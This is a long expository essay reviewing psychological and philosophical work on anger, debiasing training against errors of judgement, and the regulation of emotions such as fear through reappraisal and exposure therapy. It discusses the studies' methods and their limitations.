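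Tybur and colleagues found some support for the idea that anger protects a person's own interests. People felt angrier when the damaged jacket was their own, and more disgusted when it was someone else's. Anger went with wanting to confront the man, and disgust with wanting to gossip about him or exclude him.

If strength makes men quicker to anger, a strong man in an office may expect more deference than his colleagues have reason to give, since nobody there is going to fight. But the theory allows for sources of bargaining power other than strength. An elderly manager who decides on promotions can offer or withhold a great deal, and if her mind takes this into account, her anger could be well suited to an office.

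People also seem able to ignore strength when it is irrelevant. PsyPost's *Being big and strong counts for little in non-physical conflicts, study says* describes a game in which two players each lose money for every second they wait, and whoever waits longer wins a bonus. Players expected stronger-looking opponents to be more aggressive, but didn't give way to them any sooner. They might have given way sooner if the opponent had been standing over them.

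People who can't back up a threat may bargain by other means. Hagen and Rosenström suggest that depression can work like an involuntary strike, in which someone stops doing what others rely on until they get more help. In their analysis of an American survey, women had about 1.7 times men's odds of being depressed, and adjusting for grip strength removed the difference. But a randomly chosen man has stronger arms than a randomly chosen woman about 92 per cent of the time, so it is very hard to separate the effect of strength from everything else that differs between men's and women's lives.

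### Anger and difficult tasks

Anger may also help people when there is nobody to bargain with. In *Anger has benefits for attaining goals*, Lench, Reed and colleagues (2024) showed students pictures meant to make them angry or put them in another mood, then gave them a task. Angry students solved more difficult anagrams than students in a neutral mood, and spent longer trying. In a skiing video game, they did better on a slalom course but no better on an easy jump. Kara-Yakoubian (2024) describes the designs in more detail in *New psychology research reveals how a negative emotion can help you succeed*.

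In one experiment, 242 students worked on number puzzles for prizes and reported their own scores. Compared with a neutral state, anger also made students more likely to cheat by claiming puzzles they hadn't solved. Lench and colleagues count the extra prizes as evidence that anger helps people reach their goals. That is correct in terms of instrumental rationality, at least if nobody catches the cheating, but an employer might prefer to motivate a sales team in a way that doesn't encourage dishonesty.

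Some of the other results may have simpler explanations. Before the American elections of 2016 and 2020, people who expected to be angrier if their candidate lost were more likely to vote, but anyone who cares a lot about an election is likely both to expect anger and to vote. In the fourth study, 100 students tried to react quickly enough to win money, and the researchers provoked them in some rounds by making the time limit very short. The students reacted faster in those rounds, but a short time limit makes people hurry whether or not they are angry. Lench and colleagues later revised this study's whole results section and part of the method description in a correction. The corrected summary still reports that anger made people faster.

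It is also unclear how much of the benefit is specific to anger. Medical Xpress' *Want to achieve your goals?* (2023) notes that amusement and desire sometimes improved results too, so the benefit may come partly from arousal of any kind. The last experiment is some evidence against this, because angry students took more steps to protect their money than students who had been physically aroused without being made angry.

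### What anger costs in a bargain

Anger can lead people to give up money to punish the person who provoked them. Fabiansson and Denson (2012), in *The Effects of Intrapersonal Anger and Its Regulation in Economic Bargaining*, had 50 students in Australia give a short speech over a video link to someone they thought was another student. Half then read that their speech had been boring and a waste of time, while the rest received neutral comments. Each could then choose between $6 for themselves and $6 for the other student, or $5 for themselves, $5 for a third person and nothing for the other student. Of the insulted students, 72 per cent gave up a dollar to leave the other student with nothing, compared with 36 per cent of the rest.

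Each group had only 25 students, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The odds of punishing were 4.57 times as high after an insult, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 15. Nine of the 25 students who received neutral comments also left the other student with nothing, perhaps because they wanted the third person to get something.

The students then played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Insulted students offered less to the person who had insulted them than other students offered their partners. They also seemed to reject more of that person's offers, though this difference could be due to chance.

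Rejecting any offer loses money in that round, but it may bring better offers later. Suppose that rejecting an unfair offer costs someone $2, and that there is a probability p that it will raise what they get by b dollars in each of n later deals. Rejecting it pays on average when

p × n × b > 2.

If p is one half and b is $1, this requires at least five more deals. The students were unlikely to deal with the other player again after they left the laboratory. There are no later deals with a stranger online, so n is zero and no value of p or b can make retaliation profitable in this way.

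People may gain from showing anger even when feeling it works against them. An angry buyer, for example, may frighten a seller into lowering the price but then be too annoyed to accept it. Fabiansson and Denson cite several studies in which negotiators conceded more to an angry opponent. This fits both the recalibrational theory and Frank's idea that being known for a temper deters cheats.

In a second experiment, Fabiansson and Denson insulted all 87 students and compared two ways of reducing their anger. They warned one group that the other student seemed to be in a bad mood and told them not to take it personally. After the insult, this group spent 20 minutes writing about the conversation from a neutral point of view. The other group wrote about things like the layout of a supermarket. This calmed them for a while, but they got angry again when they had to bargain with the person who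 had insulted them. Those who had reinterpreted the insult stayed calmer and made more generous offers, averaging $3.90 out of $10 compared with $3.41. They still rejected about as many offers as the others.

The study had no group that skipped both exercises, so reinterpreting the insult may have made people more generous, or thinking about supermarkets may have made them meaner. The students also rated their anger from memory at the end. Still, the result suggests that people can succeed in feeling less angry and go on punishing others just as much.

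### Calming down and thinking again

Kjærvik and Bushman (2024) found little support for the common belief that people can get rid of anger by letting it out. Their paper, *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal*, combined 154 studies with 10,189 participants. Activities that raise arousal, such as hitting a bag, jogging and cycling, had almost no effect on anger on average (an effect size of −0.02). The results for these activities varied, so some of them may still help.

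In an earlier experiment, Brad Bushman asked students who had been insulted to hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who insulted them. They ended up angrier than students who sat quietly. The woman who keeps rewriting her reply to the stranger may be keeping herself angry in the same way.

Activities that calm the body, such as deep breathing and meditation, worked much better, with an effect size of −0.63. The average person who did them would be less angry than about 74 per cent of people who didn't. The benefit held for students and non-students, criminal offenders and people with intellectual disabilities, whether a therapist or a digital programme gave the instructions. So people don't need to be good at reasoning to control their anger, and may need only enough thought to recognise that they are angry and start breathing slowly.

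Cognitive therapy tries to change what someone believes about the person who offended them, which slow breathing doesn't do. A therapist might help a client notice the thought that a colleague left her out of a meeting on purpose, look for other explanations, and rehearse what she will do next time. Most therapists combine this with relaxation.

In 1998 Richard Beck and Ephrem Fernandez combined 50 studies of cognitive behavioural therapy for anger, with 1,640 people, and found an average effect size of 0.70. This is close to the figure for calming activities, but the two reviews covered different people and treatments, so we can't tell from them how much the work on beliefs adds. In the 1970s Raymond Novaco directly compared training people to think differently with training them to relax, in an experiment with 34 people who had chronic problems with anger. Learning to think differently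 helped more than relaxation did, and the combination helped most. But each group had only eight or nine people, and later comparisons by Jerry Deffenbacher and his colleagues found little difference between the approaches.

Cognitive therapy may have a more specific advantage when anger rests on a mistake. If the recalibrational theory is right, the beliefs most worth checking are those about how much harm the other person did, what they gained by it and whether they knew whom they were hurting. Suppose a client is angry that a colleague left her out. If she learns that he used an old mailing list, she loses her reason to be angry and is less likely to get angry again when she thinks about it. If he left her out on purpose to avoid five minutes of discussion, checking her beliefs will only confirm that she was right, and although she can still calm down, she may reasonably wonder whether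 she should.

### Whether anyone should be angry

In *On Anger*, written in the first century AD, the Roman philosopher Seneca argues that nobody should ever be angry. He divides the reaction to an insult into three stages. First, people feel a jolt that they can't prevent, like a shiver when cold water touches the skin, which he doesn't count as anger. They then become angry only if they accept the thought that someone has wronged them and that they ought to retaliate. In the third stage, they want revenge whether or not it is right and can no longer listen to reason.

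Seneca therefore thinks people can stop anger by refusing to accept that thought, and he recommends delay as the best remedy. He rejects Aristotle's view that moderate anger is useful, because he thinks angry people can no more stop halfway than someone falling off a cliff. He also thinks people don't need anger to act, since a good man will defend his father from attackers out of duty.

The evidence partly supports Seneca. People can reduce their anger, for example by changing how they interpret an insult. But anger doesn't always make people lose control. Most angry people argue without becoming violent, and the angry students in Lench and colleagues' study could still concentrate on anagrams.

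Whether his advice to wait works depends on how people use the time. Fabiansson and Denson describe an experiment in which Cynthia Wang and her colleagues made people wait before responding to an unfair offer. After a wait of two and a half minutes, those who had been writing about their feelings punished more than those who had been writing about their thoughts or a trip to the shops. After a 30-second wait, the topic made no difference.

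In *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016), Martha Nussbaum follows Aristotle in thinking that anger normally includes a wish for the wrongdoer to suffer, and she objects to this wish. If a man attacks a woman's friend, hurting him won't undo the attack, and Nussbaum calls it magical thinking to feel that it would. Revenge does make sense if the woman feels that the attack has lowered her standing and wants to lower his, but Nussbaum thinks this gives far too much importance to status. She would like people to turn quickly from anger to preventing further harm. She accepts that anger can alert people to a wrong and move them to act, and she has no objection to a rarer kind in which they are outraged and want something done but don't want anyone to suffer.

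The recalibrational theory suggests that angry people may instead want the wrongdoer to take their interests seriously. This would explain why an apology can satisfy them even when it doesn't hurt the offender much or undo the harm. If so, anger has less to do with revenge than Nussbaum thinks. But a theory of why anger evolved can't establish what angry people want, just as the evolutionary function of sex doesn't show that couples want children. The students who paid a dollar to leave someone with nothing do seem to have wanted payback.

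Amia Srinivasan, in *The Aptness of Anger* (2018), argues that critics too often judge anger only by whether it does any good. Suppose an employer cheats his workers out of their wages and sacks anyone who complains. A worker who gets angry may lose her job, but her anger is still apt, meaning that it fits the facts. The employer has wronged her, she is angry for that reason, and she is no angrier than the wrong deserves. Srinivasan thinks apt anger is a way of appreciating injustice, much as admiration is a way of appreciating beauty.

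Srinivasan argues that the worker has to choose between responding as the situation deserves and protecting herself. Srinivasan calls this forced choice an "affective injustice", which the worker suffers on top of the theft. Telling the worker that anger is counterproductive may be good advice, but it treats the problem as hers rather than her employer's. Srinivasan doesn't claim that the worker should always express her anger, or that aptness matters more than keeping a job.

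No experiment could show that the worker's anger is inapt. Research on bargaining may help her predict what will happen if she shows it, and research on calming activities may help her hide it, but Srinivasan's view is compatible with any result from either. Nussbaum's and Seneca's views depend more on evidence, because they include claims about what anger contains and whether people can keep it within limits. But evidence alone couldn't refute Nussbaum's view that people should care less about status.

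Psychology gives people a reason to be careful about treating their own anger as a sign of injustice. According to Sell and colleagues, someone who already gets the larger share can be angry at not getting more, if they have enough bargaining power to feel entitled to it. So the employer may feel as wronged by a request for unpaid wages as the worker feels by the theft. Srinivasan's standard separates the two cases because it depends on whether anyone has done wrong, and the employer's feelings can't settle that. By the same standard, the woman with the phone has some reason to be angry, since it is rude to call someone an idiot over a comment about a bus route, but it is hard to believe that the insult justifies staying angry all evening.

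## Whether training reduces errors of judgement

People usually know when they are angry, but they seldom know when they are misjudging a probability or sticking to a bad plan. Because people can't rely on noticing such errors, debiasing training is meant to prepare them in advance. Many psychologists have doubted that it works.

Daniel Kahneman was sceptical of such training, telling an interviewer in 2018 that "you can't improve intuition" (quoted in *Rewiring decision-making*, Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti, 2024). He thought very long training might teach people to stop and reason when something reminds them to, but that people rarely get such reminders in daily life, and "in the heat of argument, the rules go out the window". On this view, people can learn about biases and still be subject to them.

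*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) describes several findings that support Kahneman. Weather forecasters judge the chance of rain well but are overconfident about general knowledge. Doctors are as likely as patients to change their minds about a treatment when they read its death rate instead of its survival rate. Philosophers trained in logic are as inconsistent about moral dilemmas as other academics.

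To refute the pessimists, training would need to have a sizeable effect that lasts and carries over to new problems and real decisions. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) sets criteria for judging whether an effect lasts and carries over. To show retention, researchers must measure the bias again at least two weeks after the training. To show transfer, they must find better behaviour in a realistic setting unlike the training, among people who don't know that anyone is checking them for bias. Better performance on new but similar questions counts only as "near transfer".

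### The average effect

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) found 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. It combined 160 results from 41 of the trials. Training reduced bias with an average effect size of 0.26, with a plausible range from 0.14 to 0.39. The average trained student was therefore less biased than about 60 per cent of untrained students.

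If 15 students in a class of 30 would normally make a certain mistake, and the tendency to make it follows a bell curve, training with an effect size of 0.26 would reduce the number to about 12. That may justify an hour of training if the mistake is serious, but most of the students who would have made it still would.

The true effect could be smaller. Swaryandini and colleagues judged that every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in its design or reporting may have distorted the result. They also saw some risk that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. They couldn't tell whether students who did better on the exercises made better decisions elsewhere.

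Training reduced some errors more than others. In the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025), Swaryandini says that overconfidence responded relatively well. People keep believing that they are above-average drivers, or that a DIY job will take a weekend, because nobody tells them otherwise, and feedback can correct that. Training on several biases at once helped most. In *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, the reviewers add that games worked better than lectures, and that confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes, "proved almost impossible to budge". This is surprising, because some of the field's best-known successes are reductions in confirmation bias.

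### Games, videos and a racing team

Morewedge and colleagues paid people in Pittsburgh either to watch a 30-minute video about three biases or to play a computer game that took about an hour. In the first game, the player searches for a missing neighbour and decides what evidence to look for and how to judge the people involved. After each level, players found out how biased their choices had been, learned how to avoid the errors and did practice questions. The video explained the same biases with examples but included no practice or feedback.

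Players' bias scores fell by 46 per cent straight after the game and were still 35 per cent lower two months later. Viewers' scores fell by 19 per cent and stayed about 20 per cent lower. A second experiment covered three other biases, including the habit of judging probability by resemblance, which misleads people in the Linda problem. Three months later, scores were 24 per cent lower among players and 19 per cent lower among viewers.

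For the games, the effect sizes after two or three months were 1.11 and 1.16, more than four times the average that Swaryandini and colleagues found. But the figures measure different things, because Swaryandini and colleagues compared trained students with students without such training, whereas Morewedge and colleagues compared the same people before and after. People may do better on a second test because they have seen that kind of question before or have guessed what the researchers hope to find. Without an untrained group, researchers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the training.

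The comparison between the game and the video is fairer, because people were randomly assigned to one or the other. In the first experiment, viewers' scores for recognising and naming the biases rose from 35 to 69 out of 100, while players' rose from 36 to 59. Yet the players showed less bias. So the pessimists are right that people can know about a bias without avoiding it, but practice and feedback may reduce bias when explanation can't. The players' extra half-hour may also have helped, and in the second experiment the video did nearly as well as the game.

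Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether the effects of the first game transfer to other decisions. Graduate business students in Paris signed up to play it on various dates. In one of their ordinary courses, they had to decide whether a motor-racing team should compete on a cold day or withdraw at a large cost. One graph gave the temperatures at which the team's engines had failed, and another gave the temperatures at which they hadn't. The first graph looks inconclusive alone, but the two together make it almost certain that the engine will fail. A student who wants to race and stops at the first graph will make the wrong decision. Nobody told the students that the exercise was related to the game.

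Of the 108 students who had not yet played, 72 per cent chose to race, compared with 59 per cent of the 182 who had. Students who had played were about 19 per cent less likely to choose wrongly. (The article reports 29 per cent, which doesn't match its own figures.) The effect size is about 0.33, only slightly above the average for student training. Although most of the trained students still chose to race, the improvement is impressive because it appeared in an unfamiliar problem an average of 18 days after the training.

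The students chose their own dates, so more careful people may have signed up earlier, and the trained group scored slightly higher on a test of reflective thinking. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for these scores and for grades, and the effect remained. They also separately analysed the 50 students who had played within a day of the exercise, before or after, and who were presumably more alike. Half of the trained students in this group chose to race, compared with 86 per cent of the others.

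A harder problem is that the right answer, to withdraw from the race, was also the cautious one. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, and if the game had only made them more timid, they would still have been more likely to withdraw. Sellier and colleagues found that the difference in confidence didn't explain the result, and that trained students wrote down fewer arguments for racing. Still, a second exercise in which the evidence favoured racing would have better tested whether the game had improved the students' judgement or only made them more cautious.

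### A semester of practice

The largest lasting effects come from a university course described in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026). The course taught students five rules: not to infer a cause from a correlation alone, to remember that extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, to ignore money and effort that they can't get back (sunk costs), to compare any option with the best alternative, and not to expect a run of luck to even itself out.

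In the commitment phase, the teacher introduces each rule with a case that almost everyone gets right. In one example, a person who is allowed to choose one of three envelopes opens the first, finds $5 and keeps it without looking in the others. Students see the mistake, work out the rule for themselves and agree to it in front of the class. They also learn a jingle, such as "Causal arguments have holes if they don't have controls".

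The recognition phase takes up the rest of the semester. Students get harder cases, with the rules mixed together so that they can't tell from the week's topic which one to use. A student may have agreed that getting a spot after eating a chocolate bar doesn't prove that chocolate causes acne, but still conclude that a law worked because crime fell after it passed. The teacher reminds the student of the easy case, and the student realises they have broken a rule they defended in public. Bishop and colleagues suspect that people often already know the right rule but fail to notice where it applies.

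The study compared 113 students on this course with 284 in other introductory philosophy classes. In one question, students read about a decision based on sunk costs and rated how strong a reason the facts gave for it, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (a very strong reason). The trained students' average rating fell from 5.4 to 1.4 over the semester, while the other students' average stayed at about 5.5. The effect size was 2.01 for sunk costs, 1.42 for extreme results, 1.35 for neglected alternatives and 0.91 for causes. Training made no clear difference only on the question about runs of luck, which students had answered well from the start.

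Students still remembered a great deal sixteen months later, when they answered new questions about the same rules. Bishop and colleagues report effect sizes between 0.83 and 1.06 for the four rules where training had worked, but their analysis also includes the two earlier tests, so these figures don't measure only what students remembered at the end. Comparing the groups' average scores on the last test alone gives effect sizes of about 0.6 for extreme results, 1.0 for causes, 1.3 for sunk costs and 1.5 for neglected alternatives.

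Students picked their own classes, though, and those who choose critical thinking may be keener to change how they think, although the two groups started with nearly identical scores. Only 94 of the 397 students took the last test, and 28 of them had taken the course. Losing so many students could easily distort the result if the best ones stayed, but the groups lost similar shares, and the 28 had done about as well at the end of the semester as the trained students in general. They may still have been unusually interested in the subject.

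The test is a bigger reason for caution. It had one question per rule, in the same format as before. The researchers, one of whom had taught the course, sent it by email, which may have given former students the kind of reminder that Kahneman said life doesn't provide. Bishop and colleagues included two sound arguments to check that students hadn't learned to reject everything. Trained students accepted these almost as readily as untrained students did, although 16 months later they were a little more doubtful about one of them.

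Several differences could explain why these effects are so much larger than 0.26. The students practised for months, had grades at stake, and answered questions that closely matched what they had practised. Long practice and having something at stake might well help people in ordinary life, but the close match mainly helps them on tests.

### What lasts and what carries over

Korteling and colleagues reviewed research on such training in 2021 and found only 12 studies that met their criteria. All 12 measured whether the effects of training lasted, but 11 tested games or videos, often on the same few biases. Most found that the games still had an effect weeks later and worked better than the videos. Only one study tested real transfer to other situations. The reviewers concluded that there was not enough evidence that training substantially improves decisions in real life.

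They add that this fits the theory that biases are "hard-wired" by evolution. But a shortage of studies is not evidence that biases are fixed. Evolved tendencies can also respond to training, as a later and much larger study of Spanish schoolchildren seems to have shown.

Martínez, Matute and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, tried to reduce causal illusions among 1,668 pupils in 40 schools. In a causal illusion, people think that one thing causes another when the two are unrelated. Instructors first persuaded pupils that a metal ring would improve their strength and thinking, and 90 per cent of them said it worked at least a little. The instructors then revealed the trick and explained how to test such a claim by comparing results with and without the ring while keeping everything else the same. The session took about 90 minutes. Other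 classes, chosen at random, had a workshop on astronomy and space travel instead.

All the pupils then played the part of a doctor with 40 patients and a new drug. They decided who should take it, saw who recovered and rated how well it worked. In one version the drug was useless, because 75 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. A pupil who gave it to 28 patients would see about 21 of them recover, along with about 9 of the 12 who went without. Those 21 recoveries make the drug look effective to anyone who doesn't think about the other 12 patients.

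Trained pupils rated the useless drug lower than the other pupils did (an effect size of 0.48). They also gave it to fewer patients (53 per cent, compared with 66 per cent), so they saw more of what happened without it. Both groups gave similarly high ratings to a second drug that worked. The training therefore seems to have made pupils better at telling real causes from illusions. If it had only made them slower to see causes, they would have missed more real ones, which can be the more harmful mistake. But the working drug raised the recovery rate from 12.5 to 75 per cent, and pupils could more easily have missed a weaker effect.

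Six months later, 254 trained pupils and 94 from other classes in the same schools did a similar task about injecting hostile aliens to make them harmless. The trained pupils were still less prone to the illusion, with an effect size of 0.27. A little over half of the benefit remained after the delay and the change of story. This is near transfer by the strict definition, because the pupils were again judging a treatment on a screen in class.

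Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, studied more than half of one European country's national risk analysts, who estimate the risks of floods, pandemics and terrorism for the government. The analysts heard a 15-minute talk about biases and then worked through the racing exercise together. Confirmation bias fell among the 56 analysts who completed both tests, and by a similar amount among 116 master's students.

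The analysts were less biased than the students before the training, even on problems that had nothing to do with risk. Perhaps expertise carries over to other subjects, or perhaps less biased people are more likely to become analysts. Even after the training, they gave the biased answer to more than a third of the questions on average. Everyone took the second test on the same day as the training, and there was no untrained group, so the experiment can't show that the training's effects lasted or that it improved any government forecasts.

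On a strict reading, the evidence that training improves real decisions still comes largely from the students in Paris. The evidence on how well people retain the training is much better than the pessimists expected.

### Changing the first answer

Kahneman thought that training could at best teach people to correct their intuitions. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* (Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens, 2025) describes two studies that suggest it can also change the intuitions themselves. In one, Boissin and colleagues gave people puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. Participants gave a hurried answer and then a considered one, as in the experiments that De Neys reviewed. Half of them received a short explanation of the puzzles between two rounds of testing. Afterwards, those given the explanation were more often right in their hurried answers, when they had little chance to correct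 themselves. In the other study, Purcell and colleagues found that training made people more accurate and less affected by distractions.

If so, a trained person may not need an override. This fits Stanovich's point that practice can make a rule automatic. It would also solve the problem of missing reminders, because a person whose first answer is right would not need to remember to correct it.

Ghasemi and colleagues are more cautious about calling these intuitions logical. The argument "If the tumour disappears, the cancer is cured; the tumour disappears; so the cancer is cured" is valid. The argument "If the tumour disappears, the cancer is cured; the cancer is cured; so the tumour disappeared" is invalid, because the first premise doesn't rule out a cure without the tumour disappearing. When people rate only how believable a conclusion is, they rate it higher if the argument is valid,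 and some psychologists have taken this as a sign of intuitive logic. But Ghasemi and colleagues found in earlier work that people also give higher ratings to invalid arguments like the second one, in which the phrases match. People may be responding to the repeated words rather than to the logic.

The finding is about arguments of this form, so it doesn't directly count against the training studies, but a similar doubt applies to them. Someone who has just heard the bat-and-ball puzzle explained may have learned to distrust the obvious answer. Suppose a new version says the bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1, not $1 more than the ball. The obvious answer, that the ball costs 10 cents, is now correct, and anyone who quickly says 5 cents has learned the solution to a puzzle without improving their intuition.

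Ghasemi and colleagues also think that short training works mainly by reminding people of rules they already know and encouraging their use. The students who readily agreed about the three envelopes already knew the relevant rules. People who have never learned a rule probably need much more than a few minutes of explanation.

### Errors that respond to a rule

The sunk cost fallacy may be the easiest error to train away. The rule is short and needs no arithmetic, and it is usually obvious when it applies, because somebody is talking about what they have already spent. The rules about causes and neglected alternatives are almost as simple. Bishop and colleagues note that training tends to work less well when the rule involves a difficult calculation, such as working out the chance of disease from a positive test, where seeing the figures as counts may help more than a course in probability.

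The evidence on judging by resemblance is contradictory. Swaryandini and colleagues found this error hard to reduce, but Morewedge and colleagues reported an effect of 1.05 three months after their game. Morewedge and colleagues had no untrained group, which may explain part of the difference. Some forms of the error also have a simple remedy, such as the rule that solves the Linda problem, while others require people to weigh a description against a base rate.

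Confirmation bias can also be countered with a simple rule, which is to look for evidence that would prove you wrong. People can learn to follow it on puzzles. In one problem in the game, players had to find out whether honey had made a cake turn out well, and the right approach was to bake another without honey. The studies in which training reduced confirmation bias mostly used problems like this, where hardly anyone minds being wrong. Someone who would lose friends by changing their mind about a political question has much less reason to look for evidence against their view. This could be why Swaryandini and colleagues found so little improvement overall, though it is only a guess.

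Writing a rule is harder still for people who think they are less biased than everyone else. Training only slightly reduced this belief among the risk analysts, and how biased they thought they were was unrelated to how biased they actually were, so advising people to be careful when they feel biased is no use. Bishop and colleagues also treat errors that come from associations, such as stereotypes, or from perception, such as optical illusions, as separate cases. These errors may not involve a faulty rule that a better one could replace, which is consistent with the poor record of implicit-bias training.

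The rule about sunk costs might help the woman with the phone. By midnight she has spent hours on her reply, and not sending it may seem a waste. In a classroom, she would probably agree with the rule at once. But she isn't calm at midnight, and these studies tested students, pupils and analysts who were, so the findings may not apply to her.

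## Whether people can change fear, impulse and other emotional reactions

People can make a sensible decision while calm and fail to keep it a moment later. In *The Expression of the Emotions in Man and Animals* (1872), Charles Darwin describes putting his face close to the thick glass in front of a puff adder at the Zoological Gardens, determined not to pull back if it struck at him. When the snake struck, he jumped a yard or two backwards.

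Darwin knew that the glass would protect him, and no puff adder had ever bitten him. He concluded that his will and reason were powerless against a danger he had only imagined. But he thought the will could have some effect on reflexes. He once bet a dozen young men that they wouldn't sneeze if they took snuff, although they all said they always did. They wanted to win so much that none of them could sneeze, and they all had to pay him.

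A flinch is over before anyone can think about it. Dread of a medical result or a craving for a cigarette can last for hours, which gives people more time to try to change it.

### When people can step in

The psychologist James Gross proposed in 1998 that emotions develop in steps. A person is in a situation, pays attention to part of it, interprets it, and then reacts with feelings, bodily changes and behaviour. His process model sorts ways of controlling an emotion by the step at which people use them.

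Suppose a man dreads a family dinner because his brother-in-law always starts a row about politics. He can choose his situation by staying at home, or change it by asking the host to seat them apart. If they still end up side by side, he can shift his attention by talking to his niece. He can reappraise the row, perhaps by reminding himself that his brother-in-law has just lost his job and would argue with anyone. Or he can hide his anger behind a smile, which psychologists call suppression.

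Gross expected people to manage an emotion better if they intervened early. Once someone is furious, their heart is already racing and they have to keep monitoring their facial expression.

Most experiments compare the later steps, because researchers can easily tell people how to look at a film clip but can't easily let them choose the circumstances they live in. *Emotion Regulation*, a textbook chapter, summarises an analysis of such experiments that Thomas Webb and his colleagues published in 2012. People who reinterpreted what they saw felt and behaved differently, though their bodies reacted much as before. People who suppressed their reactions changed their behaviour a great deal (an effect size of 0.90) but not their feelings, and their bodily arousal went up. Instructions about attention made no difference on average, but that average combined distraction, which helps, with concentrating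 on the feeling, which makes it worse.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of age-related differences in instructed emotion regulation success* also found that young adults who hid their expressions felt almost the same as before (0.04). Exaggerating an expression did change how they felt (0.48), so it seems easier to strengthen a feeling by changing one's expression than to weaken it.

The newest figures come from people with mental disorders, who might find it harder to control their emotions. *Efficacy of emotion regulation strategy implementation in and across mental disorders* (Reents, Schroeder and colleagues, 2026) combined 71 laboratory studies in which researchers put people in a bad mood and told some of them how to control it. The instructions improved feelings by 0.37 standard deviations, so the average person who followed them felt better than about 64 per cent of those who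 had no instructions. Healthy people benefited somewhat more. Reappraisal and similar methods worked better than suppression or directing attention, and practice beforehand helped.

The effect on bodily reactions was only 0.09, and the effect on behaviour was 0.06, which could easily be due to chance. Reents and colleagues point out that few studies measured behaviour at all. Still, such small effects raise the question of how much the instructions change an emotion and how much they change what people say about it.

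### Reappraisal during the pandemic

The largest trial of reappraisal, *A multi-country test of brief reappraisal interventions on emotions* (2021), ran online between May and October 2020 and analysed data from 21,644 people in 87 countries and regions. Researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups and showed everyone ten news photographs about COVID-19. The first group thought about the situation differently, for example by remembering that scientists were working on a vaccine. The second looked for something good in it, such as more time with their families. The third reflected on their thoughts and feelings, and the fourth responded naturally.

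On a five-point scale, negative feelings about the photographs averaged about 2.7 in the two groups that reappraised and 3.2 in the two that didn't. The effect size was 0.39 for feelings about the photographs, 0.31 for mood afterwards and 0.24 for feelings about the pandemic as a whole. The effect on feelings about the photographs was clear in 33 of the 37 countries with more than 200 participants. For comparison, the difference in mood between people in full lockdown and people in none was 0.16.

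People who have just learned that rethinking a situation makes people feel better may report feeling better because that is the expected answer. The group that reflected on their feelings had also learned a technique that "some people find helpful". That should have raised similar expectations, though they had slightly less faith in their technique. The researchers took all their measurements in one sitting, so they can't say whether anyone felt better the next day.

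A news photograph is much easier to reinterpret than an insult or a car crash. *Which emotion regulation strategy is efficient for whom?* notes that people are less likely to try reappraisal when an emotion is strong, because it is then hard to see the situation differently. They may do better to avoid the situation.

### Treating phobias

Phobias are a hard test of whether people can change an evolved reaction. People with a phobia feel afraid as soon as they meet what they fear, and the phobia usually lasts for months or years and interferes with ordinary life. Many of them already know that they are in little danger, so a therapist can't cure them just by telling them so. Researchers can measure a fear of spiders by how close someone will go to one, so they don't have to rely on what the person says about their feelings.

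In exposure therapy, patients deliberately face what they fear, usually in steps. Someone afraid of spiders might start by looking at one in a closed jar across the room and finish, perhaps three hours later, by letting it walk over their hand. At each step the therapist may ask what they think will happen. If they expect the spider to run up their sleeve and make them faint, they can test that prediction by staying.

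In *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Mental Disorders in Adults* (2025), Pim Cuijpers and colleagues combined 375 trials of cognitive behaviour therapy, which treats phobias mainly through exposure. Psychiatric News' *CBT Most Effective for PTSD, Specific Phobias* (2025) gives the effect size for specific phobias as 1.17, higher than for any other disorder except post-traumatic stress. With an effect of that size, the average treated patient has milder symptoms than about 88 per cent of untreated patients. Only 8 per cent of patients with phobias dropped out.

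The true effect is probably smaller. Many of the trials compared treatment with a waiting list, and treatments look better against a waiting list than against ordinary care. *Efficacy of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety-Related Disorders* looked only at trials with a placebo, such as sessions with a sympathetic therapist who used no specific technique, and found an effect of 0.24. After six months it was 0.09 and no longer statistically significant. Those figures cover anxiety-related disorders in general. For phobias, *Psychological approaches in the treatment of specific phobias* (2008) combined 33 randomised trials and found that exposure did better than both placebos and other kinds of therapy.

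A single long session of exposure therapy may be enough to reduce a fear. Odgers, Kershaw and colleagues, in *The relative efficacy and efficiency of single- and multi-session exposure therapies*, found no difference in results between one session and several, and the improvements were still large at follow-up. They compared patients before and after treatment, so the figures include any who would have improved anyway. *Long term exposure therapy outcome in phobia* (2025) provides a better comparison, between people with a fear of spiders who had one session of exposure and others who learned to relax their muscles. A year later, the exposure group's fear had fallen further.

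Even so, some patients relapse, and researchers are less confident than they used to be that the benefits last. NHS Scotland's *The Matrix*, a guide to psychological treatments, recommends cognitive behaviour therapy for phobias but also recommends more trials of long-term outcomes.

### Why fear can come back

Ivan Pavlov noticed a century ago that a dog that had stopped salivating at a signal could start again after a rest, without any more training. Fear can return in a similar way. In experiments by the psychologist Mark Bouton and others, rats learned in one box that a tone meant a shock. They then heard the tone many times in a different box, without shocks, until they stopped reacting to it. When the researchers put them back in the first box, the tone frightened them again.

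The rats' fear returned without new shocks, so the harmless tones had not erased it. Bouton concluded that the rats had learned that the tone was safe in the second box but still remembered that it had meant a shock. People can react in the same way. In 2002 Jayson Mystkowski, Michelle Craske and Aileen Echiverri treated people for fear of spiders in one place and tested them a week later in either the same place or a different one. More of the fear returned in those tested in a different place.

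Craske and other therapists therefore advise patients to practise in several places and with several spiders. Someone who has held only one spider, in a clinic, may have learned only that this spider is safe with a therapist present, which won't help much when they find a larger one in the bath.

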